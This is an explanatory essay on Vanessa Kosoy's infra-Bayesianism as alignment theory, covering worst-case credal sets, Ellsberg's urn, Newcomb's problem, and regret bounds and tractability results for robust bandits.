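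Cryptography is one of Kosoy's models for what a theory could do. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure if certain assumptions hold. The proof doesn't protect a user who chooses his birthday as a password, but it narrows the work to checking the assumptions. Kosoy would similarly like to prove that an AI design is aligned within some mathematical model, or at least to have precise and well-supported conjectures about it. She doesn't think experiments alone are enough, because without a theory it is hard to tell whether a result will carry over to a larger system or a new setting. She also expects the theory to help people who never calculate with it, just as knowing what heat, work and entropy are helps an engineer reason about engines, even informally.

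All this is close to MIRI's deconfusion work. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI, named deconfusion as one of her reasons for the work. But she is more specific than Soares was about the kind of result she wants, which is theorems about how well a learning agent will do and how much data it will need.

When people ask what some subproblem has to do with alignment, she gives a general argument. If nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI without it probably won't be capable enough to protect humanity, and an AI with it will probably be misaligned, because alignment is a small target and a large unexplained effect is likely to make developers miss. The second half of this argument seems hasty, since training already produces many abilities that nobody can explain, and it is an open question how many of them matter for alignment.

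The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It uses Bayes' rule to update these weights on what it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and Kosoy lists several other gaps in it as a theory of agency. The gap that led to infra-Bayesianism is that AIXI does as well as possible on average over all the environments it considers, which doesn't guarantee that it would do well in the one we live in.

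Kosoy therefore wants a guarantee that holds for each environment separately. On her account, an agent has learned a fact once it behaves as well as if it had known the fact all along. The reward it loses before then is its regret. Evolution selected humans for tasks like gathering berries and running away from lions, yet humans can also design rockets, which she takes as a hint that such guarantees exist.

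No agent can have this guarantee in every environment. Suppose the left button leads to permanent bliss and the right button to permanent misery in one world, and the buttons are swapped in another. An agent that presses the wrong button learns which world it is in, but can no longer change the outcome. Theorists usually assume there are no such traps. Kosoy treats them as a separate problem, and infra-Bayesianism by itself doesn't solve it.

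### Realizability and the grain of truth

Most theory about learning agents also assumes realizability, meaning the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. A Bayesian learner's predictions then converge to what actually happens. Without realizability, there are few guarantees.

Suppose a learner is certain that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and considers the two equally likely at first, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of a false hypothesis. The learner would then pay almost 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next toss is heads, though the ticket is worth only 50 cents. A later run of tails could make it just as sure of the other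 false hypothesis.

Here we could add the fair coin to the list, but an agent in the real world can't repair its list so easily. It has to do calculations with all its hypotheses, so each of them must be easier to compute than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, and possibly copies of it or stronger minds, so a full description of the world won't be on the list. Even AIXI, which is uncomputable, considers only computable environments, so it can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes Bayesian agents as having a dogmatic belief that the world is computationally simple. They assign it probability one, so no evidence can change it.

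The trouble is especially clear with two learners. Alice and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies. In each round, both choose heads or tails, and Alice wins a point from Bob if the choices match and loses one to him if they differ. Each tries to learn the other's strategy from the earlier rounds. A Bayesian player learns to predict her opponent if she gave his actual strategy positive probability at the start. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth.

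Suppose Alice's list contains only simple patterns such as "always heads" or "copy my opponent's last choice". If Bob follows one of these, she will find it and win almost every round. But Bob is a learner with the same list. He weighs all the patterns against Alice's record, forecasts her next choice and plays the opposite, and this strategy is not one of the simple patterns. Alice can add "a learner who considers all the simple patterns" to her list. If Bob makes the same addition, his new strategy is again missing from her list. If he doesn't, her list includes him but his doesn't include her.

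The players also cannot both have exact models of each other. Alice would match Bob's choice and Bob would choose the opposite of Alice's, but no pair of choices satisfies both rules. If Alice tried to find Bob's choice by simulating him, she would have to simulate him simulating her, and so on forever.

MIRI's researchers got round this using reflective oracles, which is one possible approach. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it may answer at random where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. It can be used to construct a large class of strategies in which both players have a grain of truth. Suitable learners then end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain much by changing strategy. Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and all the players have to use the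 same one. Two AI systems from different developers would have no obvious reason to do so.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy instead lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution, so it gives every event a definite probability. In the simplest version of infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of distributions. "Convex" means the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means it includes its boundary. For a single event, a credal set gives an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

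The value of a payoff f under a credal set C is its worst-case expected value:

E_C[f] = the minimum of E_p[f] over all distributions p in C.

With the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens has a worst-case value of 30 cents, and a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't has a worst-case value of 55 cents. These add up to 85 cents, but the two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, since one of them is sure to pay. Worst-case values therefore don't add up the way ordinary expected values do. The 15-cent difference equals the width of the interval, which is how much the hypothesis leaves open.

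The agent chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Diffractor (Appel's online name) and Vanessa, calls whatever picks the worst member of the set "Murphy".

For example, suppose that in an infinite sequence of bits, the even-numbered bits are always 0 and the odd-numbered bits could be anything. The matching hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every even-numbered bit is 0 with probability 1. In some of these distributions the odd-numbered bits are random, in others they follow a pattern, and in others no computer could generate them.

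On each turn, the agent can guess the next bit or pass. A right guess earns a point and a wrong guess loses one. On even turns, the agent guesses 0 and is sure to earn a point. On odd turns, every definite guess has a worst case of −1, because the set contains a distribution under which that guess is wrong, so the agent passes. Over 1,000 bits, it is certain to earn 500 points.

Averaging all the distributions in the set, as a Bayesian might prefer, gives a single distribution with definite probabilities for the odd bits. If the average treats those bits as tosses of a fair coin, the agent will accept a bet that gives 3 points for a correct guess and takes away 2 for a wrong one. Someone who controls the odd bits and can predict the agent's guesses could then make it lose every time.

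To learn which hypothesis is right, the agent puts a prior on credal sets. If set Cᵢ has weight wᵢ, then the value of a plan with payoff f is

w₁E_C₁[f] + w₂E_C₂[f] + …

An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and an ordinary average across hypotheses. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the even bits are all 0 or all 1. It can guess 0 on the first even turn, then keep guessing whichever bit it saw on that turn. Over n even turns, it earns n points if the even bits are all 0 and n − 2 if they are all 1. Its regret is therefore at most 2 points, regardless of the length of the game or the values of the odd bits.

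This example slightly overstates infra-Bayesianism's advantage. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI relies, also learns to predict a computable pattern like this one when the rest of the sequence is uncomputable. So a preference for simple hypotheses may give an ordinary Bayesian learner some protection when the world is outside its hypotheses. Their theorem covers only the prediction of fixed patterns. The open problems Kosoy lists include extending it to random patterns and to agents that take actions.

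Logical induction also works without realizability, but a logical inductor only predicts. For an agent whose actions affect the world, a hypothesis has to cover what follows from each policy, which is a complete plan of what to do after every possible history. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore assigns a set of distributions over histories to each policy.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a famous case of missing probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and each winning bet pays $90. The credal set contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3, black has any probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest.

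| Bet on | Expected payoff with no black balls | Expected payoff with 60 black balls | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Black | $0 | $60 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $90 | $30 | $30 |
| Black or yellow | $60 | $60 | $60 |

An infra-Bayesian agent prefers red to black, and prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Many people make the same choices, although no single distribution can justify both. The first choice requires black to have a probability below 1/3. The second pair of bets only adds yellow to both sides, so preferring "black or yellow" requires black to have a probability above 1/3.

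The agent can also do better by tossing a coin. If it bets on black after heads and on yellow after tails, its chance of winning is half of 2/3, or 1/3, whatever the urn contains. This mixed bet is worth $30, although a bet on either color alone is worth nothing.

A rule for valuing payoffs is concave if the value of an average payoff is always at least the average of the payoffs' values. Kosoy finds it more elegant to build the theory on this property than on sets. An infradistribution is then a concave rule that gives every payoff a value and never gives a larger payoff a lower value. Every credal set defines an infradistribution, but some infradistributions don't correspond to any credal set. These are necessary once the agent starts to update its beliefs.

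### Why ordinary updating breaks plans

The obvious way to update a credal set is to condition every distribution in it on what the agent has seen. An agent that does this may abandon its own best plan halfway through. Diffractor and Vanessa demonstrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails", but it doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

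- In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves the question of what to say when it lands heads. Before the toss, the expected rewards are:

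| Plan if the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Among plans that don't involve randomising, the best is to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each environment on this. Saying "heads" then earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 and 1. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent becomes indifferent between them. A bonus of 0.1 for saying "heads" at this point would make it switch. Judged from before the toss, the switch would still be a mistake, because it would lower the worst case from 0.5 to 0.3.

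An ordinary Bayesian doesn't have this difficulty, because an average over environments splits into one part for heads and one for tails, and the agent can maximise each part separately. A worst case doesn't split this way, because Murphy has to pick one environment for the whole plan. His choice depends partly on what the agent would have earned after tails, and conditioning on heads discards that information.

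An a-measure keeps it. It is a pair (m, b), in which m is a probability distribution scaled down by the chance of what the agent has observed, and b is the expected reward from everything that might have happened instead. The value of a payoff f is then m(f) + b, where m(f) is the scaled-down expected value of f. After heads, both environments have a scale of 0.5, but b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. The agent therefore calculates

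"heads": min(0.5 × 1 + 0.5, 0.5 × 0 + 0.25) = 0.25,

"tails": min(0.5 × 0 + 0.5, 0.5 × 1 + 0.25) = 0.5.

These are the worst cases from the table, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final step rescales the values so that guaranteed rewards of 0 and 1 have values 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the ranking. The full theory uses closed convex sets of a-measures. For technical convenience, it also allows "sa-measures", which can have negative parts, but these appear only in intermediate steps.

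Oddly, under this update rule, what the agent should do next can depend on what it would have done in a situation that never arose. Suppose the agent had been committed to saying "heads" after tails, which was a bad idea. Then b is 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" is now worth 0.25 and saying "tails" is worth 0, so the better choice has changed, even though the agent has seen the same coin and knows the same facts about the environments. The update also depends on the agent's utility function. Kosoy accepts both points. Anyone who thinks beliefs should depend only on evidence will find this hard to accept, but a worst-case planner can't keep to its plans without something like it.

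### What the theory owes to earlier work

Very little of the static part is new. Statisticians, philosophers and economists had long used sets of distributions, under the name of imprecise probability, to describe uncertainty that nobody can put a number on. Economists often call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for choosing by worst-case expected utility. They also described an update rule equivalent to Kosoy and Appel's, though in different mathematical language. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes infradistributions as a generalisation of credal sets, which generalise probability distributions.

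Kosoy told AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she began. She thinks the main novelty of her work is connecting it with reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn from reward by trial and error. Economists had mostly used worst-case choice to describe decisions under given beliefs. Kosoy wanted to know whether an agent could start with many partial hypotheses, learn which are true, and come close to the best reward that the true ones guarantee. The other novelty is an application to puzzles in which someone else can predict the agent's behaviour.

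### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor called Omega offers an agent two boxes, and the agent can take either the first box alone or both. The second box contains $1,000. Omega has already put $1 million in the first box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes, because the agent can't change what is already in them. But agents who take only the first box leave with $1 million, while agents who take both leave with $1,000.

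A hypothesis in reinforcement learning describes which observations follow which actions, so it can't directly include the claim that Omega foresees the action. A credal set can leave Omega's prediction open, but with this alone the agent still takes both boxes, because the first box might be empty. The worst case is $0 for taking only that box and $1,000 for taking both.

Diffractor and Vanessa therefore add a rule, which they call the Nirvana trick. If the agent ever does something that contradicts Omega's prediction, it goes to a state of infinite reward:

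| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy never picks an environment in which the prediction is wrong, because that would give the agent infinite reward. The agent therefore plans as if Omega will predict it correctly, so it takes one box.

Assigning infinite reward to an event that never happens follows naturally from worst-case reasoning if the theory allows empty credal sets, though Kosoy at first thought of it as an ad hoc device. No distribution applies after an impossible event, so the credal set is empty. The minimum of an empty set is infinity by convention, so the worst-case reward is infinite. In a later review of the introduction, one of its authors wrote that the device "pops straight out when you make all the math as elegant as possible".

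One might still suspect that the agent takes one box only because someone wrote the answer into its hypothesis. Kosoy replies by imagining that the game repeats and the agent has to learn how it works. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the first box is always full. Taking both boxes would then be better, but the agent refutes this hypothesis the first time it takes both and finds the first box empty. It will never see anything that refutes the hypothesis with Nirvana, because Omega is never wrong. This reply seems adequate as long as the prior includes the right hypothesis, which the designer still has to ensure.

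A similar calculation works for counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent a million dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. Being the kind of agent that pays is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950.

Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that conditions on heads will refuse to pay because paying looks like a pure loss, but an infra-Bayesian agent will pay. In the environment where Omega predicted payment, the constant b is $500,000, the amount that the prize after tails adds to the expected value. Refusing there would contradict the prediction and lead to Nirvana, so the worst case for refusing is the environment where Omega predicted refusal, which is worth nothing. The worst case for paying is worth $499,950.

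Kosoy concludes that infra-Bayesianism formalizes updateless decision theory, the proposal that an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning anything. MIRI's researchers had worked on that theory without completing a formal version. One restriction is that, with infinite rewards, the agent's policy can't itself be random, since even a tiny chance of contradicting the predictor Omega would be worth an infinite amount. Diffractor and Kosoy let the agent use a random number generator only as part of the environment, and the generator may turn out to be biased or insecure.

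A more serious limit appears when the first box is transparent. Suppose Omega fills it only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't prove the prediction wrong. Murphy can choose this environment without sending the agent to Nirvana, so the agent no longer gains from being disposed to take one box.

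Kosoy and Appel call the missing condition pseudocausality. It requires that what happens to the agent doesn't depend on what it would do in situations with zero probability. Adding noise can restore it. If there is a small chance that the box will be full regardless of the prediction, the situation has a positive probability and Murphy has to take it into account. The agent can also add noise to its own actions, as learning algorithms often do to explore. Kosoy told AXRP that her fixes were "a little hacky". Perhaps an agent shouldn't be expected to do well when it can lose money over choices it never faces, but she wasn't sure of that. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) works through the opaque, transparent and noisy versions of the problem, and states a theorem linking optimal play to pseudocausality.

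### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Kosoy calls the theory "sort of pessimistic". In Ellsberg's urn, the agent wouldn't pay anything for a ticket that pays $90 if the ball drawn is black, or for the same ticket on yellow, but it would pay up to $60 for both together. In everyday life, planning for the worst might make an agent too cautious even to leave the house.

Diffractor and Vanessa answer that the worst case is only a lower bound, and that the agent will do better than its guarantee if no adversary is choosing the environment. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the agent gives up real opportunities to raise that lower bound. If the urn happens to contain 60 black balls, an agent that bets on red earns $30 on average when it could have earned $60 by betting on black.

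A better reply is that the agent is pessimistic only within each hypothesis. Suppose it gives a weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that leaves the number of black balls open, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that exactly 45 are black. The ticket on black is then worth

0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $45 = $22.50.

An agent with many precise hypotheses as well as vague ones will often behave much like an ordinary Bayesian. If it can draw from the urn repeatedly, it should eventually do about as well as the most informative true hypothesis guarantees. Whether and how fast it can learn this depends on the family of hypotheses, and a large part of the later work is proving such regret bounds.

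Pessimism is also correct in some cases. In matching pennies, Bob's gain is Alice's loss, so she should assume that he will do his worst. If she tosses a fair coin each round, she is sure to break even on average without any model of Bob. This avoids the grain-of-truth problem for this game, though Kosoy describes the result for such games as trivial. In 2021, Kosoy expected, but had not yet proved, that infra-Bayesian agents would converge to rationalizable strategies (best replies to some reasonable belief about the opponent) in games where the players' interests partly overlap.

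The objection still applies to the choice of which hypotheses to include. If a set contains every possible distribution, the worst case is usually the same for all plans, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. If a set is so narrow that it excludes the true distribution, its guarantee doesn't apply. The theory also measures success against what a hypothesis guarantees, so an agent can meet the standard easily if its only true hypotheses are vague. Infra-Bayesianism will be useful to the extent that the world has regularities simple enough to compute and strong enough to act on, and the formalism can't establish that it does.

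Agnostic learning is a less pessimistic way to deal with an incomplete list of hypotheses. Learning theorists compare the learner with the hypothesis closest to the truth, and allow the learner to lose more reward the further that hypothesis is from the truth. Kosoy argues that this approach can be translated into infra-Bayesian terms by using hypotheses whose guarantees weaken as the true environment moves away from them. But she doesn't see how the alternatives to infra-Bayesianism could reproduce its treatment of Newcomb's problem. That treatment works because Murphy avoids every environment where Omega's prediction is false. An agent that gave fixed odds to Omega's two predictions would expect infinite reward from either choice, and without Nirvana it would take both boxes.

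## From infra-Bayesian definitions to learning algorithms

A worst-case guarantee doesn't help an agent that can't learn which hypotheses are true, or that would take too long to calculate how to act on them. Since 2024, Kosoy and her collaborators have studied both problems in some of the simplest settings of learning theory. They have proved several theorems about how fast an infra-Bayesian agent can learn, and in October 2026 they added an algorithm that provably runs in a reasonable time.

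### The robust bandit game

Most of this work concerns bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only what the chosen arm yields. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a version in which each hypothesis only partly constrains an arm's outcomes. Kosoy and her collaborators now call this version a robust bandit.

The learner knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the number of rounds T, and the reward r(x, y) that it gets if arm x produces outcome y. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm. Before the game, an adversary secretly picks one hypothesis, h\*, as the true one. Each round then has four steps:

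1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in the credal set h\*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner gets the reward r(x, y).

The adversary may use everything that has happened so far, including the learner's latest choice. The value v\*(x) of an arm is its worst-case expected reward under h\*, and V\* is the value of the best arm. The learner's regret is

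R_T = T × V\* − expected total reward.

If this grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the true hypothesis says that arm 1 pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays $1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Arm 2 has the better worst case, so V\* = 0.4 and the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is $400. If arm 1 actually pays 70% of the time and arm 2 only 40%, a learner that always picks arm 2 earns about $400 and has no regret, even though always picking arm 1 would have earned about $700.

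Agnostic learning would count this as a regret of $300, because it makes no assumption about the environment and compares the learner with the best strategy in some class, such as the strategies that always pick the same arm. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that no learner can meet this standard for some infinite classes of strategies, and that it is usually unattainable in reinforcement learning, where actions have lasting effects. Robust bandits instead make a weak assumption about the environment and use a less demanding benchmark.

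The benchmark is stricter than the example suggests, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis will do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the list also includes the hypothesis that arm 1 pays at least 60% of the time, the learner has to earn nearly $600.

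### Traffic lights and grazing lines

In one of Kosoy's examples, a learner sets a small city's traffic lights each day. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another runs from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how they will divide them between the beach and the cinema. The split may depend on the weather, the films, or the lights themselves.

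An arm is a choice of red and green times at the two intersections, and the reward is minus the drivers' total waiting time. If a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 60, a third of the drivers meet a red light and wait 15 seconds on average, so the mean wait is 5 seconds. A hypothesis specifies only two numbers, the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the crossing road. In the worst case, all the residents take the road with the longer wait, so timing both intersections alike gives the best guarantee. The learner still has to estimate the two numbers to decide how much green time to give the leisure traffic.

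Standard bandit methods don't fit this problem. Stochastic bandits assume that each arm's outcomes follow a fixed distribution, but the residents' habits can change from day to day. Adversarial bandits allow for such changes, but with infinitely many arms, the reward must vary in a regular way from one arm to the next. That condition can fail here because drivers might abruptly switch roads when a red light lasts longer than some threshold.

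Kosoy's algorithm extends UCB (upper confidence bound), which assigns each arm the highest value that is still plausible and picks the arm whose value is largest. If that arm is worse than its assigned value, the learner gets evidence of this, so it can't make the same kind of mistake too often. In Kosoy's version, the learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what the adversary will do within it. The algorithm's regret is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If there is a clear gap between the best arm and the rest, the regret can be logarithmic in T.

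The proof requires that each hypothesis constrain only the average outcome, and that the permitted averages form a flat slice, such as a line or a plane, through the space of outcomes. The traffic example qualifies because the two kinds of leisure trip have a fixed sum. Ranges such as 0.3 to 0.7 don't qualify, and Kosoy found that simple problems with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. Adding coordinates to the outcome, such as the square of the reward, makes the form less restrictive, because hypotheses can then constrain the averages of those coordinates too.

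The bound also depends on geometry. Suppose the possible average outcomes fill a disc of radius 1, the reward is the horizontal coordinate, and the vertical coordinate averages h under the true hypothesis. The permitted averages then form a horizontal chord, and the worst case is its left end, with a reward of −√(1 − h²). If h = 0, an error of 0.01 in the learner's estimate of h barely changes the worst-case reward, but if h = 0.99, the chord is near the top of the disc and the same error can change that reward from −0.14 to −0.20.

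A number S measures how far the slice is from grazing. For every point p that satisfies the constraints but lies outside the set of possible outcomes,

distance from p to the possible outcomes ≥ S × distance from p to the permitted outcomes.

For the chord, S is the sine of the angle at which it meets the circle. S is 1 when h = 0 and about 0.14 when h = 0.99. The regret bound gets worse as S gets smaller. Kosoy proved lower bounds for special cases, which show that any general bound must depend on S, the dimension of the hypothesis class, and a second geometric quantity, R.

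### From single choices to sequences

In a bandit problem, no state carries over from one round to the next, but most interesting tasks take several steps. Appel and Kosoy cover some of these tasks by treating a whole plan for an episode as a single action and everything that happens in the episode as its outcome. They then ask which hypothesis classes are learnable at all.

Their tool is the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary hypotheses. A good learner should either earn nearly the best reward or learn something useful. Let M̄ be the learner's current estimate of how the environment works. The learner chooses a probability distribution p over actions, and the coefficient is the smallest value it can achieve for

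the largest regret under any hypothesis M with E[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε²,

where the average is over actions a drawn from p, and D is a distance between distributions. The condition picks out the hypotheses that the learner can hardly tell apart from its estimate while it acts this way. For example, a learner that never tries arm 2 can't distinguish a world where arm 2 is excellent from one where it is useless, so its regret might be large. If it tries arm 2 often enough, one of those worlds drops off the list.

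Appel and Kosoy made three changes for robust hypotheses:

- They measure distance in one direction only. A fair coin is consistent with the hypothesis that heads has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so the distance from the coin to the hypothesis is zero. The distance from the hypothesis to the coin is positive, since the hypothesis also permits biased coins.
- They calculate regret from the reward that the estimate M̄ predicts, because the real adversary may not do its worst.
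- They replace the sharp cutoff at ε² with a gradual one, so a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts half.

An algorithm based on the coefficient also needs a way to produce the estimates. Averaging past outcomes can fail badly because the adversary may change its behaviour, so the estimator instead imitates a prediction market, as the logical induction algorithm does. The resulting upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret of order T to some power below 1.

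One application is to Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The environment is in one of several states, and the current state and the learner's action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a robust version, each combination of state and action has a set of probability distributions over the next state, and an adversary chooses among them. Appel and Kosoy imagine a household robot for which ordinary probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when pushed, but not what the people in the house will do.

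For N states, A actions, and T episodes of H steps each, they prove a regret bound of order H√(N³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was of order H²(NAT²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better once T exceeds N⁷A/H⁶. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this threshold is about 40 episodes, but with 100 states it is 400 million. Both results need the weaker benchmark, because for some of these problems the regret against the best fixed plan in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

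The same theory improves the bound for Kosoy's linear bandits, reducing its dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class from Z² to Z. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether a polynomial-time learner can achieve √T regret in these decision processes.

### Predictions that name several answers

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, removed both rewards and probabilities to study partial hypotheses by themselves. Each hypothesis h assigns a set of permitted labels to every question x. The learner answers with a set α of labels and then sees the actual label y. Its answer is correct if

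y ∈ α ⊆ h\*(x).

The learner is overconfident if it leaves out the label that occurs, and underconfident if it includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. One of Kosoy's examples is predicting the next character in a Python program. After "2=" the next character has to be another "=", while after "2==" it could be "3" or "x" but not "#". A good learner should predict only "=" in the first case and list the possible characters in the second.

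In classical online learning, where each question has a single right answer, the number of mistakes in N rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that ambiguous learning also has an intermediate case, with about √N mistakes. For example, suppose there are n questions, and both labels, 0 and 1, are possible for every question except one, whose label is always 1. If the learner answers {0, 1} to the exceptional question, it makes an underconfidence mistake that it can't detect, because the label 1 fits its answer. To find the exception, it has to risk answering {1}, and each time a 0 appears, it has made a mistake but ruled out only one question. An adversary with n² rounds can force n − 1 mistakes. If the supply of questions is unlimited, the adversary can therefore force about √N mistakes in N rounds.

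This standard is stricter than the one for robust bandits, where the learner doesn't have to know everything the true hypothesis rules out as long as it earns enough reward. The results also require the true hypothesis to be on the list. That is a much weaker assumption when hypotheses can be vague, but Kosoy didn't study what happens when it fails.

The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the bandit work in 2025, and the Conference on Learning Theory accepted both later papers. Learning theorists evidently find the mathematics sound and interesting, and the work has received more outside scrutiny than most theoretical alignment research. But none of these results shows that a learner could do the necessary calculations in practice.

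### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak looked for a class of robust bandits that a computer could handle. In their linear robust bandits, the arms form a ball and so do the outcomes (a disc in two dimensions, an ordinary ball in three). The reward is a linear function of the arm x and the outcome y. Each hypothesis says that the average outcome satisfies a set of linear equations,

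Cy + Bx + d = 0,

and the learner doesn't know the matrices C and B or the vector d. The hypotheses must also stay clear of the grazing case, as S measures it.

The learner's task is easiest to see without noise. Suppose the residents in the traffic example split their trips (0.5, 0.2) on average in one period and (0.1, 0.6) in another. A linear constraint that permits both also permits every other point on the line between them, so the learner can add the whole line to the set of averages it considers feasible. If the residents always chose (0.5, 0.2), the learner would never discover the rest of the line, but this wouldn't hurt its performance.

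Real observations are noisy, so one new average can't establish a whole new direction with certainty. The learner instead keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, in the space of vectors w = (1, x, y). A matrix V describes its shape, and a vector w lies inside if

p(w) = wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1.

The ellipsoid is long in directions that the learner has seen and thin in the others. The first version of the algorithm works in blocks of n rounds:

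1. For each arm, find the average outcomes that lie inside the ellipsoid. These are the learner's current guess at what is feasible.
2. If some arm has no such outcome, choose that arm. Otherwise choose the arm whose worst guessed outcome gives the highest reward.
3. Play the arm for n rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the resulting vector w lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid by adding wwᵀ to V. Otherwise leave it alone.

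The learner is optimistic because its guess contains too few feasible outcomes, so the worst of them looks better than the true worst case. If a block produces no surprise, the arm did nearly as well as the learner predicted, and the block's regret is about √n. There are at most T/n of these blocks, so their total regret is about T/√n. A block that does produce a surprise can add regret of up to n times the range of the reward. But each surprise more than doubles the determinant of V, which is bounded, so there are only about log n of them. The total regret is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3).

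The second version doesn't wait for the end of a block if the evidence is already clear. It scores each arm by

U(x) = the minimum over outcomes y of [r(x, y) + λ × p(1, x, y)],

so outcomes outside the ellipsoid count too, with a penalty that grows with their distance from it. A block ends as soon as its length times p, calculated for the average outcome so far, reaches 1. A very surprising outcome can therefore end a block after a few rounds, while an arm that behaves as expected can go on for a long time. There are about log T blocks, each of which costs about λ, and a further cost of about 1/λ per round. With λ = √T, the regret is of order √T. Over a million rounds, that means about 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

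No learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, because linear robust bandits include ordinary linear bandits, which already force regret of that order. The regret bound also contains the factor (1 + 1/S)², which is 4 when S = 1 and about 65 when S = 0.14, so the bound is still large for nearly grazing constraints.

Choosing an arm is the hard part of the computation, because the learner has to find the arm that maximises a quantity that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the problem has. Daniel Bienstock had already proved that an algorithm can solve such problems approximately in polynomial time.

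Kosoy and Pathak say that they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then improved the bound to √T using their notes. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs over many rounds of feedback. The paper came out in October 2026, so few other people can have checked it yet.

### Where efficient learning stops

Small changes to this setting make it intractable. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which most computer scientists think no fast method exists.

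| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Efficient learner with low regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| Polytope, such as a cube | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | The outcome's coefficients vary with the arm | NP-hard |

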